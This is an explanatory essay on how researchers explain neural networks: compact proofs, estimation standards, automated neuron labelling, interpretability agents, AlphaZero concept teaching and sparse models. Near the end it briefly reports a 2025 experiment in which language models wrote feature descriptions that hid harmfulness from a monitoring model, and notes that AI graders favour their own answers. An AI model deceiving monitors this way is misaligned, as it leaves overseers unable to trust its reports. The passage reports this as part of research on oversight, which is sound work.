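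The networks give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Suppose we can show that when the largest number is 50, it gets at least 90% of the attention. Suppose also that 50 would lead every other answer by 10 if it got all the attention, and would trail by at most 20 if the other numbers got all the attention. Its lead is then at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the answer is correct. This calculation covers all 125,000 ways to choose the other three numbers from those below 50. But if we could guarantee only 60% of the attention, the lead might be as low as 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The proof would then fail for these inputs, even if the network always got them right.

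Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave stronger guarantees. The method has also helped with a disagreement, mentioned by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, between two groups that gave incompatible explanations of networks trained to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross and Jaburi, could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found a more complete explanation that drew on both, and used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks. The proof took about a third as long as checking every input.

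A proof can fail even when the explanation is right, because it has to allow for the worst case at every step, and the details the explanation leaves out add up quickly. A hundred random errors of size 1, some positive and some negative, typically add up to about 10, but a proof may have to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues consider this a major obstacle, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

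The Alignment Research Center asks for explanations that give accurate estimates instead of proofs. We can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. If the outputs have a variance of σ², the average squared error after n runs is σ²/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. The center proposes that a good explanation should let us estimate the average from the network's weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing, and that if it doesn't, the explanation is missing something.

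The advantage of an explanation is clearest for rare events. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when two detectors are both on, and each is on for one input in a thousand. If the detectors are independent, the alarm goes off for one input in a million. Ten thousand random inputs will almost certainly trigger no alarm, but someone who knows the mechanism can calculate the rate by multiplying. But if the detectors always come on together, the rate is one in a thousand, so a good explanation must also include how they are related.

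In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of very rare outputs in small language models. Extrapolating from the models' usual activations was more accurate than plain sampling. But searching for inputs that produced the rare output, then correcting for the bias the search introduced, was more accurate still. So a method can beat plain sampling without explaining how the network works, and a fair comparison must use the best sampling method available. The standard also doesn't require that a person can follow the explanation.

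In January 2026, the center released a collection of tiny networks on which people can try to meet the standard. One of them, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. At the time, the center's own researchers could not fully explain that network.

### Choosing among the explanations that pass

If several explanations pass every available test, a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect reasons that philosophers of science have proposed and call them explanatory virtues. A good explanation should fit the data that researchers used to find it and predict new data. It should unify different observations, appeal to general laws where it can, and be simple. It should also be "hard to vary", a requirement they take from the physicist David Deutsch: no small change should improve it. They measure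 how good an explanation is by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. If we measure complexity in bits, a special exception that makes the explanation 10 bits longer is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as probable.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find current methods weakest at unifying explanations and finding general laws. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, even when circuits for different tasks share parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity.

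They think these virtues are signs that an explanation is true. This is easy to accept for prediction and unification, because an explanation that covers more cases has had more chances to fail. It is harder to see why a simple explanation should be more likely to be true than a complicated one that fits equally well.

There are also several ways to measure simplicity, and they can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation includes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Suppose one autoencoder describes some activations with a single feature from a list of 100,000, and another uses two features from a list of 100. The first uses fewer features, but the second has the shorter description, because it takes about 17 bits to pick one item from 100,000 and only about 13 to pick two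 from 100. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length avoided some problems caused by counting features, including a tendency to split one feature needlessly into several.

Simplicity might be evidence that an explanation of a neural network is true, because training sometimes favours simple solutions. In the network that adds modulo 113, weight decay removed the memorised answers and left a much more compact method. But weight decay favours small weights, which a person might not count as simple. Most people would find it simplest to say that this network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if necessary. That account is wrong about what happens inside the network, even though it predicts every answer correctly and is much shorter than an account with five circles and their sines and cosines. Simplicity also misleads in the example with two copying units,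 where both of the smallest circuits are false explanations because the network has one more unit than it needs.

A short explanation is worth working with because it is easier to remember and use, but that is not a reason to believe it. Simplicity may also be evidence that an explanation is correct, depending on how closely the researcher's measure of simplicity matches what training favours. Researchers could help investigate this by training many networks to use known circuits, collecting all the explanations that pass the usual tests, and counting how often the simplest one is right.

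## Understanding when machines do the research

Explaining a single circuit by hand can take several researchers months, and a large language model may have millions of neurons. No group of people could describe them all, let alone test every description. Researchers have therefore begun to give this work to language models, which at first only described neurons but now also design experiments.

### Describing neurons automatically

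In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description such as "words for pets". A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and some other passages, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. An ordinary program then compared the predictions with the real activations.

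The score was essentially a correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "the cat saw dogs" are 0, 8, 0 and 8. From the description "words for cats", GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, which scores 0.58. From "words for pets", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which scores 1 even though the predictions are too high, because correlation ignores scale.

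Most of the descriptions scored badly. When the test mixed random passages with ones that strongly activated the neuron, 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, the score at which a description accounts for about half of the variation. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% did. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues obtained from AI agents in 2026 were much more useful, though the two projects used different tests. Even a description that scores well doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with the neuron's activity.

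### Agents that design experiments

Bills and colleagues had fixed the whole procedure in advance. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 choose its own experiments. They told it which attention heads and layers made up a circuit, and it studied these components one at a time. In each round it read its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose what to try next. Some experiments swapped activations between prompts it had written. The model averaged 4.5 rounds per component. For the circuit that identifies who received a gift, it tried sentences in which people talked instead of giving, and one with a company in place of a person.

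Another model compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response, also seemed competitive, so designing experiments had apparently made little difference to the agent's score.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude could recite the gift circuit from memory, down to the positions of individual heads, although it never mentioned recognising the circuit during the experiments. The experts' descriptions were not always reliable either. They had described one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

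To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. The explanations hardly got worse until about 70% of the results were shuffled, then got much worse. So Claude did use the evidence, because shuffling would have made no difference if it had only been reciting. The explanations could have held up until then because Claude was relying on memory, or because the mixed results still showed the real patterns.

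They also devised a test that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so exchanging heads within one of the agent's groups should change the predictions less than exchanging heads from different groups. By this measure, the agent's groups were better than random ones in all five circuits tested. On average, the agent's groups were clearly worse than the experts' groups in three circuits and about as good in two.

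Memory is less of a problem when the circuits are unfamiliar and someone knows the right answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the small transformers that Gupta and colleagues had trained to carry out known steps. An agent had to sort each component into one of five kinds, describe its job in words, and say what the whole circuit did. The best scores among the four language models they tried were 79% for sorting components and 83% for identifying the circuit's task. The sorting score is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components were of the same kind, so an agent that always gave that answer would have scored 44%. The written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

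The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis. Most failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or never settled the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better programming will fix the crashes, but a badly chosen test that runs without errors is more dangerous because it produces a confident wrong answer.

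These circuits had about two components on average, so success on them is weak evidence that a whole language model could be explained this way. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten components.

### Explanations that nobody can read

If agents become reliable, they could produce an explanation of a large model that runs to millions of pages. Mathematicians already have something similar. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that one can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They also proved by computer that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program can check it, so there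 is excellent reason to believe the result, but nobody has learned from the proof why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

An explanation can be too long for anyone to grasp and still be an explanation. But it matters why it is long. The record of a network's arithmetic is long mainly because most of it is irrelevant to the answer. A list of birthplaces is long because the facts are independent of one another. That kind of length is harmless because people can look up the part they need, as they do with a country's laws, which no lawyer knows in full. If each page made sense only to someone who had the other million in mind, the explanation would be useless to people, though a machine might still use it to predict what the network will do.

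In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all this. He was writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to check, so his "opacity" includes what Simon and colleagues call complexity. Because he defines opacity relative to a particular knower, a network could be essentially opaque to people but not to a machine with a better memory. But Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that computational irreducibility leaves some questions with no shortcut, even for AI.

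### Whether a person has to understand

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and chemistry. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has faced a version of this problem with his own programs, which design physics experiments. People usually need weeks to understand a new design. One program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones physicists had developed over decades. Krenn and his colleagues could calculate that the designs worked, but after half a year of study they still could not understand the idea behind them.

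According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn calls a physics full of such solutions the "dystopia of future science". He thinks it would defeat the purpose of physics, which is to understand everything from first principles. Science may still face pressure in that direction. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that AI scientists will probably do better without people and could replace the basic concepts people use to describe the world.

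Krenn does not think this outcome is inevitable. He and his colleagues built a program called Theseus around de Regt's account of understanding. Theseus draws quantum experiments as simple graphs and removes every unnecessary part. The physicists saw at once from one of these graphs why a design worked, and they extended it to more complicated cases. Krenn and Champion now want a "Teacher AI" that would explain other machines' discoveries, answer questions and set exercises to test its students' understanding.

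Other philosophers doubt that one person has to grasp the whole. In 1985 John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have collected or checked all the evidence alone. He concluded that either people can know things by trusting others who have the evidence, or the group is the knower. In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published their joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. If that is good science, an explanation of a neural network could perhaps also be spread over many people, instruments and programs.

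At CERN, however, each part of the detector has someone who understands it and can explain it to the others. Thousands of physicists also understand the outline, including why the collisions reveal the particle's mass. Krenn and his colleagues lacked such an outline for their detectors. The CERN example therefore supports dividing the details among many people more strongly than it supports leaving people out. Hardwig was also writing about knowledge, which a person can take on trust. Someone who trusts a colleague's explanation may know that it is correct without understanding it well enough to apply it to a new case.

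A defender of the spread-out view can answer that the group has this ability even if no member does. A team that could use its programs to predict, repair and redesign networks would have most of what engineers want from understanding. The arrangement would be weakest when two programs gave conflicting answers. If nobody on the team could follow how either program reached its answer, the team would have to choose by track record, which is a poor guide in unfamiliar cases.

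### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to measure how much of a machine's knowledge people can acquire. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

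AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction in its activations that was stronger throughout the preferred one. For example, if two activations are 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 in a worse one, the first activation is enough to separate them. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if examples of the concept helped another AI player improve in similar positions. The concept also had to be new, so they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction more accurately than patterns from human games.

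Four of the world's best grandmasters took part. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers, has drawn on the educational theory that people can learn things slightly beyond what they can do alone. Top players seemed the most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn its ideas. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

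| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, so that Black would want to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which exposed Black's king and made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

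Four people are too few to establish much, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues, who call their result a proof of concept, mention this possibility but think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied equally odd puzzles unrelated to the concepts would have helped show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts themselves.

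The grandmasters' understanding was probably partial, even if their improvement was real. They could sometimes apply an idea in a new position, which is one of the abilities Hills associates with understanding. Another is stating the idea, and even Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would be unhappy with methods they could not explain to their peers. The grandmasters also learned about chess rather than about the network, so a person who has mastered one of these concepts may see why AlphaZero's move is good without knowing how the network's layers found it.

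### Whether AI will understand itself first

People who work on a theory of deep learning often hear that they shouldn't bother, because AI will soon work out on its own how deep learning works. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. They add that a theory people can follow gives them a starting point for overseeing AI systems.

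The first reply is a good reason to work on theory now, but it does not affect who will complete the theory. The second is a forecast from April 2026, and it looks less certain now because AI has since become much better at mathematics. A theory of deep learning takes more than proofs, because somebody has to decide what to measure and which experiments would expose a mistake. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested were weakest at this kind of work, though nothing in the results suggests a permanent limit. The third reply holds whoever finds the theory. Even if an AI system produced a complete account of neural networks, people would still need to understand enough of it to judge whether it was safe to rely on.

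That judgement is difficult when the explanation comes from the same kind of system as the one it explains, because the two may make the same mistakes. Language models also tend to favour their own answers when grading, so Khan and colleagues had two different models grade every description and kept the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human judges.

A model could also mislead people deliberately. In a 2025 experiment by Lermen and colleagues, language models described harmful features in ways that scored well but hid the harmfulness from a monitoring model. The usual score does not protect against this because it measures only how well a description predicts activations.

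Checking an explanation can be much easier than finding one. A simple program can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Most explanations of networks are not proofs, but people can still test what they predict. Choosing what to test is harder. If a description leaves out a rare phrase that makes the model misbehave, a test on random texts will almost certainly miss it too. Researchers could reward a second AI system for finding such omissions, but this works only if the second system neither misses the same things as the first nor has the same incentives to withhold them.

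### Building networks that are easier to explain

Physicists have to study atoms as they are, whereas engineers can redesign a neural network to make it easier to understand. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist (not the Simon of learning mechanics), discussed this difference between natural and artificial things in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). People adapt artificial things to a purpose, so those things could have had a different form. He also argued that complex systems are easier to understand if their parts affect one another only weakly, because we can then study each part almost separately. In an ordinary neural network, however, nearly every unit in a layer connects to the layers around it. Training sets the weights of these connections, but engineers can restrict the values it can give them.

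In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They gave the models simple tasks involving computer code and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task when they replaced every activation outside it with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

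One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. This small circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. A person can follow every step, which is rarely possible in an ordinary language model.

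Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading chatbot this way soon. Cammarata retrained an image network so that its last layer became far easier to interpret, without making the network larger, which suggests that interpretability does not always require so much extra computing. But he used a different kind of change, in a network that only classifies pictures.

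The sparse models show that gradient descent can find methods that people can follow, at least for simple tasks, but ordinary models may use different ones. In the experiments on modular addition, changing the attention layer was enough to switch a network from the Clock to the Pizza, and forcing most weights to zero is a much bigger change.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse model together with mappings between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model, so that changing a unit in the sparse model would produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one. This worked in some early experiments. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of mappings, and in both cases they can mislead if they are too flexible. And if the ordinary model can do something that the sparse one cannot, studying the sparse model won't explain how.
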